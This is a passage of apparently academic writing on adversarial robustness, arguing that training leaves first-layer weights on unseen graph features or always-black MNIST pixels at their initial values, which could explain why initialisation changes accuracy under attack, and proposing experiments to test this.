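The linear mechanism could explain part of the effect of the starting variance. Training updates depend only on the labelled nodes and the nodes near them, so first-layer weights on features that occur only elsewhere in the graph keep their starting values, like the frozen weights of a linear classifier with too few samples. An attack that only edits edges can use these features because they are already in the graph, though it cannot use features that no node has. Ennadir and colleagues did not measure the unchanged weights separately, so for now their result only resembles the linear one.

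They also compared four initialisation methods for an ordinary network on MNIST. Clean accuracy was similar, but accuracy under an attack of size 0.1 differed by about 60 percentage points between the best and worst methods. The linear mechanism may explain this gap, because training cannot change the first-layer weights attached to pixels that are black in every training image. Restricting the attack to those pixels would test this explanation. So would restricting it to the other pixels, and if the gap then disappeared, the untrained weights would be its likely cause.
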